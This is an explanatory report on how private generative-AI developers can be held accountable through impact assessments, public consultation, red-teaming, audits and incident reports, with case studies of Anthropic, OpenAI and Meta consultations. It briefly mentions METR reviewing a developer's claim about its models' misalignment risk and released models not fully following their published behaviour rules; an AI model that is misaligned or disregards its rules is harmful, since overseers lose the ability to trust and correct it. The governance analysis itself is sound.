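# Combining accountability tools for private developers of generative AI, and what stands in the way

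## The tools, the people who use them, and what combining them means

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or computer code on request. Private companies, acting as developers or deployers, build most of the widely used ones. A developer trains a model or substantially extends what it can do. A deployer, such as an airline that puts a chatbot on its website, builds a product or service on a model, often one that another company made. These companies' decisions about training data, safeguards and release dates affect people who have no vote on those decisions and usually cannot see how the companies made them.

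An accountability tool is a procedure that makes a developer explain, test or answer for what it builds. Five are common: impact assessments, public consultation, red-teaming, audits and incident reports. Each misses problems that another might catch, so researchers and policymakers repeatedly recommend using several together. Whether combining them achieves more than producing a set of separate documents depends on what information is shared between them and whether anyone can make the company act.

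### An actor and a forum

People often use "accountability" as a loose term of praise, much like "openness" or "good conduct". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower one whose presence or absence can be checked. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

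A forum is a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor's obligation can come from law or custom, or the actor can impose it on itself, as a company does when it volunteers for an audit. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and they can include rewards. For Bovens, accountability differs from merely providing information because the actor may face consequences, even if no one ever imposes them. Those consequences can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement but usually cannot order a remedy, so parliament secures one by putting pressure on the minister. Similarly, an outside tester seldom has any power over an AI developer, but the arrangement can still count as accountability if someone else acts on the tester's findings.

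Under this definition, neither publishing information nor consulting people is enough to make a developer accountable. Nobody in particular has to scrutinise published information, and consultation gathers opinions before a decision, with no justification or judgment afterwards. A developer could therefore publish a long technical report with every model and survey thousands of its users without being accountable to anyone. Both practices still supply useful material, and a consultation becomes part of an accountable relationship once somebody later checks what the company did with the answers.

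Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied the same scheme to AI. The forum might be a manager who reviews a development team, a stakeholder group that starts an audit and publicises the results, or a regulator. Kun adds a last stage, in which the developer updates the system, because the purpose is to improve future conduct rather than to punish. Kun also holds that there is no accountability without sanctions, whereas Bovens preferred the broader word "consequences" so as not to exclude ombudsmen. Kun judged in 2025 that neither customers nor the law put enough pressure on AI developers to make their products reliably accountable. By contrast, makers of Wi-Fi equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers won't buy a hotspot that works with only some devices, and car companies accept roadworthiness inspections because the law requires them.

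### The five tools

*Assessing AI*, a survey for the digital-rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (Bogen, 2025), found that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The term "red-teaming" alone covers different kinds of testing. Some companies do it to discover unforeseen harms, which calls for a broad mix of testers who can explore freely. Others do it to check whether a particular safeguard holds, which calls for specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. If a company says only that it "red-teamed" a model, readers cannot tell which kind of testing it did or whether anyone fixed the problems the testers found.

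Vague names matter more once one team has to work from another team's results, so the terms need fixed meanings:

- An **impact assessment** is a written study, begun before release, of whom a system could harm, how badly, how likely that is and what the company will do about it.
- **Public consultation** is an organised way for people outside the company to give judgments that the company says it will consider.
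- **Red-teaming** is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that someone can repair the weakness. A close relative is the flaw report, a documented weakness that an outsider sends to the developer, whether or not harm has occurred.
- An **audit** is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on.
- An **incident** is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it, and an **incident report** is the record of one.

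| Tool | When | What it examines | Who runs it | Evidence it yields | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | From before release, with later revisions | Possible harms and the people exposed to them | Usually the developer or deployer | A reasoned list of expected harms and planned safeguards | Harms nobody imagined; whether the safeguards work |
| Public consultation | Before the company settles a policy or design | What outsiders want, accept or object to | The company, sometimes through a contractor | Recorded opinions, votes and reasons | How the system behaves; whether the answers changed the decision |
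| Red-teaming | Mostly before release, and again after large changes | How the system fails under attack | Staff, hired specialists or volunteers | Concrete failures and the inputs that produced them | How often failures occur in ordinary use; that no other weakness exists |
| Audit | Before or after release, once or at intervals | Whether a system or company meets stated criteria | An internal team, an audit firm or independent researchers | A conclusion with the evidence behind it | Anything outside the criteria or beyond the auditor's access |
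| Incident report | After harm or a near miss | What happened, to whom, and the system's part in it | Developers, deployers, users or journalists | A dated account of a real event | How common the problem is; harm that nobody noticed or reported |

"Evaluation" is the general word for any measurement of a system. A benchmark score is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when an examiner compares it with a criterion and draws a conclusion. "Assurance" is the confidence that such a conclusion deserves, which some auditors grade in levels. Each use of "audit" also needs to specify what is being audited, because a clean result in one kind of audit doesn't imply a clean result in another. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) distinguishes audits of the company's governance, audits of the model before release, and audits of the applications that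 others build on it.

The five tools serve different parts of Bovens's definition of accountability, but none of them carries consequences on its own. An impact assessment mostly provides explanation, red-teaming is a rough form of questioning, and an audit comes closest to judgment. An incident report can start the process again.

### First, second and third parties

What a tool can prove also depends on who uses it. In the usual scheme, which Bogen sets out, a first-party review is a company's assessment of its own products, a second-party review is done by a reviewer under contract to the company, and a third-party review is done by someone more independent than that. Some reviewers don't fit neatly into these categories. Many companies have internal audit departments, which check their colleagues' work but have less of a stake in a launch than the team that built the product. At the third-party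 end, the research nonprofit METR has tested advanced models in partnership with their developers, and has warned against mistaking this for meaningful oversight.

For generative AI, it is more practical to define a third party as anyone outside both the developer and its contracted suppliers of the system under review. This definition includes paid audit firms and treats how payment affects their findings as an explicit, separate question.

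People with more access to a developer's systems tend to have less freedom to investigate them and publish what they find. Employees can study a model months before release, read internal documents and talk candidly to the engineers, but they may need permission to pursue an awkward question, and the company can pick the tests most likely to come out well. Reviewers under contract get part of that access but have a motive to keep the client happy. Journalists, academics and advocacy groups without such ties can ask what they like and publish the answer, but they can usually study only the released product, when harm may already have begun. They may also not notice that the company has changed the model since their last test. Bogen gives the example of a system that passes a statistical test for bias while relying on unacceptable stereotypes, which outsiders miss because the outputs do not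 reveal them. Embedded assessment is meant to avoid this trade-off by giving third-party evaluators access comparable to that of employees.

### From findings to consequences

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) gives the clearest official account of how findings about an AI system might lead to consequences for its developer. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, published the report in March 2024 after collecting more than 1,400 public comments. The report describes three steps. Developers supply information through documentation, disclosures and access to their systems. Evaluators use it for audits, red-teaming and other tests. Their results then feed into liability, regulation and the market, through which a company can face consequences for what the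 evaluators found.

Liability is the clearest example of how the tools interact. A job applicant rejected by an automated system may not know that software was involved, and would struggle to prove discrimination without records of how the software worked. Disclosures and audits can supply that evidence. They can also help the defendant by showing that the company took care, and one organisation that commented warned of "liability-washing", in which companies seek outside audits to escape liability.

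Regulators also struggle with systems whose workings they cannot see, and the same inputs help them use their existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has in some cases required companies to destroy algorithms they developed from unlawfully obtained data. In markets, accountability works through labels. Goodman's model is Energy Star, the US government's mark for energy-efficient appliances, which lets shoppers reward a good product without understanding the test behind it. An AI label would need clear measures and certifiers with credibility, which is hard to earn.

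The chain can break at any link. Goodman notes that if a developer makes red-teamers sign nondisclosure agreements, their findings may never reach the people who could act on them. The last link, consequences for developers, is the weakest, both in practice and in the proposed designs. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that don't, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the law creates no new liability for the harm itself. Goodman treats the shape of AI liability as largely outside the NTIA report's scope, and Mökander and colleagues leave aside who should conduct audits and how to ensure that they lead to action.

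### What public agencies have and private developers lack

Some of the best-known proposals for these tools were written for government. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out a process for public agencies that buy or use automated decision systems. The agency discloses the system, the public has a period to comment, and a period for due process challenges follows. This process can rely on duties that American agencies already have, but private developers have no general equivalent of those duties.

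The first tool is access to records. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a US federal agency, but the Justice Department's guide *About FOIA* states that the act gives no access to records held by private businesses. In *What is the Freedom of Information Act?*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, mentions an exception for contractors that maintain records on an agency's behalf. That exception may cover records of a developer's government work, but not records of its decision to release a chatbot to the public.

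Federal agencies also normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule and take comments before adopting it, a procedure called notice and comment, and a court can review what the agency did afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* examines algorithmic tools in public health and environmental regulation that are subject to both notice and comment and judicial review. Agencies preparing environmental impact statements even had to respond formally to every comment, including those that had little to do with their work, according to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023). A developer, by contrast, can invite comments and answer none, and a critic ordinarily can't ask a court to decide whether a release was reasonable. The critic has to identify a law that the company broke, or an injury for which a court will award damages.

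The contrast between agencies and companies is not absolute. A legal duty to assess and reply does not guarantee much. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* also recounts how environmental statements came to be used to justify projects instead of to hold anyone to the predictions in them. And the law does reach some private developers, since the European Union's AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. But outsiders can sometimes force an agency to release information, while with a company they mostly have to rely on voluntary disclosure, negotiate, or get a legislature to require it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst argues that because an impact assessment draws on expertise and information that only a system's creators have, technology firms will inevitably keep some discretion over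 it, and the process needs their willing cooperation.

### Having several tools and combining them

Accountability tools are combined when one tool's output changes what the next one does. For example, if an impact assessment warns that teenagers may ask a chatbot for advice about medicines, red-teamers might spend a week posing as teenagers with questions about medicines. A handoff is the point where one tool's output becomes another's input, and it is real only if the later tool would have gone differently without the earlier one. A company can use all five tools without combining any of them. One team could write an impact assessment, another hire red-teamers, and a third commission an audit, with each filing a competent report that the other two never read.

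*Auditing large language models* (2023), by Mökander and three other researchers, proposes three kinds of audit that must pass information to one another. An audit of a model produces a report on its limitations. The auditor of a product built on that model uses the report to check whether the product's designers took those limitations into account. Product audits produce logs of what happened in use, and an audit of the developer's governance checks whether the company has any way to absorb that feedback. Mökander and colleagues claim that the three kinds of audit give effective assurance only when someone coordinates them. The claim comes from a proposal rather than a trial, but the reasoning is sound enough, because identifying a model's limitations doesn't protect anyone if the product's auditor isn't told about them.

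Handoffs can also run from the public back to the evaluator. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, would have each report include a form for disputing its claims and name the team that must respond. Confirmed objections should lead to a correction or further evaluation. Bogen wants a similar loop in which open-ended exploration supplies questions for precise tests and then finds what those tests were too narrow to detect.

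Passing material from one tool to another can create shared blind spots, which are problems that several tools miss for the same reason. If the assessors, the red-teamers and the auditor all rely on the same company-written description of a model, an omission in it will mislead all three. Their agreement will then look like independent confirmation, even though it rests largely on one source.

Using more tools is not automatically better. In *Smart regulation*, which is mainly about environmental policy, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) use "smorgasbordism" for the mistaken belief that it is better to use every complementary instrument than the fewest that will do the job. Some combinations help, some do harm, and the effect of others depends on the setting. Voluntary programmes work well on top of a minimum performance standard, because willing companies can exceed the minimum while the rest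 must still meet it. They add little to a rule that prescribes a particular technology, because a company either installs it or doesn't.

Gunningham and Sinclair's best case of a working combination comes from nuclear power. After a near meltdown at an American plant, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself. The institute relied on education, peer pressure and shaming, which failed with some laggards. After five years of frustration, it turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. The two bodies had been in close communication, so the regulator's threat came as the next step in a sequence. But Gunningham and Sinclair write that gradual escalation is too risky where a mistake could cause imminent and irreversible damage.

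## Impact assessment: deciding in advance what could go wrong

Impact assessment usually comes first among the five tools. Suppose a company plans to launch a homework chatbot for teenagers, built on another developer's language model, and has to assess it. Companies word and order the procedure differently, but a full version has seven tasks:

1. Describe the system, including its training data, the people who will use it, the countries and languages it will serve, and any uses the company can imagine but doesn't intend.
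2. List the people the system could harm, and how. Teenagers may ask the chatbot about medicines instead of algebra. People who never use it can suffer too, such as workers who label disturbing training material.
3. Rate how severe and how likely each harm is.
4. Set thresholds for how much risk the company will accept.
5. Choose safeguards against particular harms, such as having the chatbot refer dosage questions to a pharmacist.
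6. Record the residual risk, meaning what remains once the safeguards are in place.
7. Name the person or committee that can approve the release or stop it.

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* divides the severity of a harm into scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how far it can be put right). Its example of an irremediable harm is a chatbot recommending self-harm to a user. Likelihood is a separate estimate, which can draw on experience. For example, if 20% of a chatbot's users report violent content, more of it is likely.

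A common formula for risk multiplies likelihood by severity, which can mislead. Suppose an embarrassing answer has a severity of 1 and occurs in one conversation in 100, while the poisoning of a teenager has a severity of 1,000 and occurs in one in 100,000. Both risks score 0.01, though few people would treat them alike. The OECD expects a company facing both kinds of risk to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

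Thresholds depend on what a company calls its risk appetite. Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, explains that if a use is too risky without safeguards, the company usually adds some and checks whether the residual risk is acceptable. Appetites differ even within a company. One told Berrick that it tolerated no cybersecurity risk but would accept some risk in lending to teenagers. Companies haven't settled on who approves the riskiest uses. Some have committees drawn from legal, security and privacy teams, and the decision can go as high as the chief executive.

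### From environmental law to company practice

Impact assessment comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. Before a federal agency goes ahead with a project that could seriously damage the environment, it has to study the likely effects. Selbst recounts that the requirement affected private companies early on because courts applied the act to any project that needed federal money or a federal permit. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the act's duties were essentially procedural, so an agency that had studied the damage properly could still choose the damaging option. Selbst thinks this ruling established the American idea of an impact assessment as a duty to study and document.

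Reisman and colleagues adapted the method in 2018 for algorithms used by public agencies, and added a plan for outside researchers to examine each system once it was in use. They contrasted their proposal with the data protection impact assessment, which European privacy law requires of companies as well as public bodies when they process personal data in risky ways. A company has to consult the regulator if it finds a high risk, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment, and the process doesn't include a review by outside researchers.

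Companies' impact assessments have grown largely out of the data protection version. Berrick found that chief privacy officers increasingly run AI governance, and that companies adapt their existing privacy questionnaires to cover AI. This saves effort, but it means companies started from the version that involves fewer outsiders.

### What companies report doing

Berrick's study was a project of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with corporate members. Its staff began in spring 2024 by reading companies' public governance documents and listing the events that trigger an assessment. More than 20 member companies, from industries including software, travel and finance, discussed the list at a workshop that summer. Interviews and further meetings brought the number of companies consulted to over 60, and the forum announced the results in January 2025.

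The companies took part anonymously, which may have made them more candid, but nobody else can check their accounts. The sample leans towards companies that had already joined a privacy organisation. Berrick seldom says how many companies "many" and "some" refer to, and doesn't systematically separate developers from deployers. The study is therefore better evidence of the problems companies run into than of how common any practice is.

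One of its main findings is that many companies assess the same system several times. The first assessment may determine whether a team can start building, and others follow during development, around launch and at intervals afterwards. They do this partly for legal reasons. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, called for a new assessment of high-risk systems every year and after certain changes. Companies also reassess systems because products gain new features and uses, and because some faults appear only after release. One such fault is concept drift, in which the patterns a model learned stop matching the world. Repeated assessments also show whether the safeguards are still working.

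Assessments made before and after release measure different things. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a 2021 conference poster, points out that assessors working before release must rely on earlier uses, laboratory tests and design records. After release, they can try to establish what the system caused by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the release. In the homework chatbot's first assessment, assessors could only guess how often teenagers would ask about medicines, but in a later one they could count the questions.

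Deployers also struggle to get the facts they need from the developer of the underlying model. Sometimes the developer is protecting commercial secrets, its training data is too large for anyone to describe well, or the deployer is talking to a salesperson who doesn't know the answer. Berrick adds that companies may scrutinize models from well-known suppliers less. But a supplier's reputation is poor evidence of how its model will perform in a particular use, such as a chatbot that answers questions about painkillers.

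### Three current forms, and the harms each can miss

The OECD guidance has the widest reach of the three. It applies to companies that supply data or hardware for AI systems, build the systems, or use them. Each company works out whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through a business partner. In one scenario, a company building a skin-cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from looking at them. The buyer is linked to the harm, and may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying without addressing the problem. The guidance also covers the water that data centres use and the surveillance of workers.

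Impact assessment can miss minor harms, because companies deal with the most significant risks first and may never get to one that affects many people slightly. It can also miss uses that customers don't disclose or the company doesn't expect. In a second scenario, a company sells workplace monitoring software to a business that regulators have reportedly fined for union-busting, and so contributes to the harm that follows. But if a university says it wants the same software for a productivity study and then secretly monitors its staff, the seller has not substantially facilitated the harm. That seems fair to the seller, but developers of general-purpose models face this situation constantly.

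ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), from two international standards bodies, sets out a common structure for carrying out and documenting impact assessments. It covers who is responsible, when to assess, how to set thresholds and how to approve the results. Companies document the system's intended and unintended uses, its data, the people it affects and foreseeable misuse. If two companies follow the same headings, an auditor can compare their assessments. The introduction mentions harms as varied as discrimination, environmental damage and job losses. But each assessment covers one AI system, which makes it easy to miss harms that build up across several. The OECD guidance warns that systems that are harmless separately can be dangerous when they interact. The standard is also guidance for a process that each company runs itself, and an affected group that wants to check a company's work against it has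 to buy a copy, currently for 181 Swiss francs.

Leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish risk frameworks. A typical framework picks out a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will need if a model has them. A risk report then gives the company's conclusions about particular models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's law on the most advanced models, known as SB 53, builds on this practice. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to verify developers' claims. California still has to settle, among other questions, how detailed the frameworks should be.

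Catastrophic-risk frameworks cover the narrowest range of harms. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributes to one teenager's poisoning, the harm falls far below that threshold, as does the harm from a hiring tool that rejects older applicants. A developer may address such harms elsewhere, but readers can't tell from its catastrophic-risk framework whether it does. However, these frameworks attract a kind of scrutiny that ordinary impact assessments rarely get. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

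### When the uses aren't known in advance

A developer that releases a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will do with it, whereas an environmental assessor knows whether a company is building a dam or a pipeline. Customers may write their own instructions for the model, train it further on their own data or connect it to other software, and any of these can change how it behaves. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that assessing the model in isolation can't adequately reveal concrete harms, because they arise from the combination of model and application.

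Likelihood is the hardest thing to estimate. Companies in Berrick's study could think of harmful uses for such models but could not say how often people would attempt them. Assessment is also difficult because, as the OECD notes, a company may be linked to harms through hundreds or thousands of businesses that use its system. The OECD recommends looking first at the general areas where the danger is greatest. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes mapping evaluations onto the components of a product to show which parts nobody has tested and which organisation is responsible for each part. Dividing that responsibility between developer and deployer is also difficult.

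The case against assessing models alone is convincing for a harm like unfair hiring, which depends on what the employer asks the model to do and whether anyone checks the result. It is weaker for harms that a model can cause in any product that uses it. If a model memorised private information during training and repeats it on request, the developer can discover that without knowing who its customers are. Developers can check in much the same way for knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon, which is one reason their frameworks can be organised around capabilities.

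*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) proposes starting with what happens to people once a system is in use. This approach draws on the experience of affected communities, and evaluators with little money or technical access can use it. But the paper concedes that data on impacts does not yet exist, and somebody has to be harmed before there is anything to record. Gradual release is a reasonable compromise. The OECD suggests widening access in stages as evidence about risks comes in, which lets assessors study some real use while fewer people are exposed.

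### Companies marking their own work

A company that assesses itself chooses the harms, the thresholds and usually the assessors, so it can define the risks so that it knows it will pass. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, object that the company is both the actor and the forum, in Bovens's terms. They expect what legal scholars call legal endogeneity, in which companies decide for themselves what complying with a vague law means and their version gradually becomes the accepted one. Impact assessment could then become a formality.

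Their deeper objection is that assessments record "impacts", which are stand-ins for harms, chosen because assessors can measure or categorise them. An environmental assessor measures pollutants in a river, while the harm is a sick child downstream. Metcalf and colleagues show how much the two can differ, using the 2018 human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which Facebook commissioned from a consulting firm. The assessment listed as an impact that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence, but it didn't mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Together with public pressure, it led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military. But it came after the violence, and no outside body could use it to require Facebook to do more.

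All of this can happen even when companies act in good faith. Selbst argues that companies translate rules into the terms they already work in, chiefly profit and efficiency. He cites research in which employers preferred to talk about diversity instead of discrimination, because diversity was easier to justify as good business. Another study found that companies took data security more seriously than consumer privacy, because the effect of security on profits was clearer. Berrick similarly found that many companies used impact assessments to look for risks to the business itself, such as losing control of intellectual property. Executives may also push back when risk managers call a use very risky, and ask them to concentrate on managing the risk instead.

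Selbst nevertheless defends impact assessments. They are meant to make companies think early about harm and to leave a record of what they decided and why. He expects commercial pressure to get in the way of the early thinking, at least at first, but the record can help policymakers even if compliance is patchy. He also cites research suggesting that the translation into business terms can help, because companies took privacy more seriously once it became part of ordinary corporate risk management.

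*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article first published in 2019, proposes a stricter duty. Its "human impact statement" would commit a company to preventing discrimination as well as studying it. The company would also have to explain why it chose its design over the alternatives. Selbst doubts that this duty would survive in American courts, because the Supreme Court made the environmental act's substantive goals unenforceable.

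The objection is right that a company shouldn't have the final say on its own thresholds. The argument from documentation is the best reply, but it works only if someone outside the company eventually reads the documents. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have required large companies to assess certain systems but let them keep the results private. Metcalf and colleagues note that opponents in a lawsuit could still have obtained the results, but lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed.

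### Writing claims that testers can check

Testers and auditors can use an assessment only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false. Many assessments will struggle to provide these, since companies told Berrick they often couldn't tell whether a safeguard had brought a risk down to an acceptable level. Some risks have no standard measure, and a chatbot that behaves well in tests may behave differently with real users. The maker of the homework chatbot might therefore write something like this:

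> After mitigation, the risk of unsafe advice to teenagers about medicines is low.

No test result could contradict that sentence, because "unsafe" and "low" can mean whatever the company later needs them to mean. A testable version would be:

> When a user who says they are under 18 asks in English how much of an over-the-counter painkiller to take, version 2.1 will suggest more than the maximum dose on the packet in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If testing does not support this, the head of safety will not approve release.

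Testers can now work out how much evidence they need. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, they would still see no failures in 1,000 independent conversations about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. They would see none in 3,000 only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean run of 3,000 is therefore fairly strong support for the claim, provided the test questions resemble the ones teenagers really ask.

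An auditor can check whether the company set the figure before seeing the results, whether it released the version it tested, and whether the head of safety kept to the rule. The wording also makes clear that the company hasn't promised anything about Spanish, prescription drugs, or teenagers who don't give their age.

Testing for doses above the packet maximum is precise, but it is only a proxy for the harm, which is a teenager being poisoned. The chatbot could meet the target and still assure a 15-year-old who has already taken too many tablets that there is no need to tell a parent. The assessment should therefore state the harm alongside the measure, so that red-teamers can look for ways to cause it that the dosage test doesn't cover.

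## Public consultation: bringing outsiders' judgments into company decisions

When the maker of the homework chatbot accepts one excessive dose in 1,000 conversations, it decides on behalf of teenagers and parents. Whether that figure is right depends on how people weigh the danger against the help they get from the product, so no test can show it. Companies can ask people for their judgment through public consultation, which has four main forms.

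A survey is cheap and can put the same questions to people across a whole country, but it mostly collects first reactions to questions the company wrote. In a comment period, the company publishes a draft and anyone can respond for a fixed time. Comment periods tend to attract organisations and people with strong views. A workshop brings together a few people with direct experience of a problem, such as school nurses. They may describe a harm that no survey would have included, but the group is too small to show how common that harm is. In a deliberative forum, a sample of the public receives briefing material and has time to debate before answering. Their answers are more considered, but forums cost more, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the result.

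### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about city planning, ranked eight forms of participation by how much power they give people. Her ladder runs from "manipulation" at the bottom, through consultation and partnership, to "citizen control" at the top. She criticised the lower forms as tokenism because they let people speak without changing who decides.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) uses this ladder to rank the methods that people in AI companies mention. It puts surveys and requests for comment at the bottom, workshops and user testing in the middle, and citizens' juries and other deliberative methods near the top. It also puts impact assessments and audits near the top, which seems too high because companies mostly assess themselves.

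How much power a consultation method gives the public depends on what the company commits to do with the result. A citizens' jury has little power if the company can set aside its verdict, while a survey gives respondents a lot if the company has promised to adopt the result. In practice, most attempts at public participation in AI only inform or consult people, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how governments oversee AI.

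### What companies were doing in 2022

Groves and three colleagues worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people from commercial AI labs and three outside experts, then sorted the transcripts into themes. When asked which methods they had used, most interviewees instead listed methods they had heard of. They most often mentioned asking outside specialists, rather than members of the public, to comment on a product.

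The sample was small and drawn from 47 personal invitations, and many who accepted were already interested in the subject. That bias strengthens the main finding, because if even enthusiasts could describe little participation at their companies, there probably wasn't much. However, some interviewees may not have mentioned confidential projects. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

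Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each run public consultations with roughly 1,000 people or more and published at least part of what they did.

### Anthropic: a constitution written by the public

Anthropic trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, which teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. A small group of developers had chosen the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public for a constitution instead.

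A survey firm recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools couldn't balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that this kind of training couldn't instil, such as a duty to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

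To choose among them, the researchers used software to sort voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B that agreed:

> score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If group A is twice as large as group B, a statement liked by 95% of A and 50% of B has 80% support overall and would easily win a majority vote. But its score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, well below the cutoff of about 0.72. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula partly avoids this problem, since it protects a minority large enough to form its own voting group. But it doesn't protect people scattered across both groups, such as wheelchair users, who could be outvoted in each. Even so, the public's constitution placed more emphasis on people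 with disabilities than Anthropic's did.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and the public's put more weight on objectivity. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, while its scores in mathematics and language hardly changed. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

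Only the constitution differed in training, so it must account for differences like these. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from the public's values, because the public's list was also phrased more positively and the researchers had merged and reworded statements before training. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between those principles. The paper compares two research models, so it shows that public input can change a model, but not that it changed the Claude that customers were using.

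### OpenAI: from grants to a changed rule

OpenAI began by paying other people to design consultations. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically which rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried video discussions, tokens that let people show how strongly they felt, and a chatbot that drew out people's values.

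Most of the lessons in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) are about how difficult it is to consult the public. Opinions could change from one day to the next. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and a team in the Philippines found that speech recognition software struggled with Tagalog and other local languages. One team produced guidelines for the United States that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Yet every session included a few people who objected strongly to any restriction on what an assistant could answer. The grants led to prototypes and to a new team at OpenAI that would try to build public input into its models.

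In August 2025 that work produced OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sample requests and explained their choices, rather than commenting on the document itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

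That 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. OpenAI chose the requests, and it acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the rules.

Staff and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, shows one rule before and after revision. The new version makes clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or candidate, provided the content doesn't manipulate a particular group. OpenAI (2025) used the same wording in the Model Spec it published that October. According to OwnYourAI, many participants also wanted more political content tailored to individuals or groups, and many supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI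 rejected the proposal for tailored political content because of the risk of mass political targeting, and postponed allowing erotica until it had better safeguards.

Changing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour will change. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, the subject of the rule that the company later reworded. OpenAI accepts in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models still don't fully follow the Model Spec. It published a set of tests with that article, which makes it easier to see where the models fall short.

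### Meta: deliberation with Stanford

Meta runs deliberative forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They use Deliberative Polling, in which organisers poll a sample of people, let them discuss the subject, and poll them again. The forum on generative AI involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Participants considered what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. One of the two online sessions covered how chatbots should give advice, as Democracy Technologies reported, and the other covered how they should interact with people.

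Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, held that November, extended the arrangement to Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere. Its 503 participants in India and the United States discussed how people should use AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, and where users find them most valuable.

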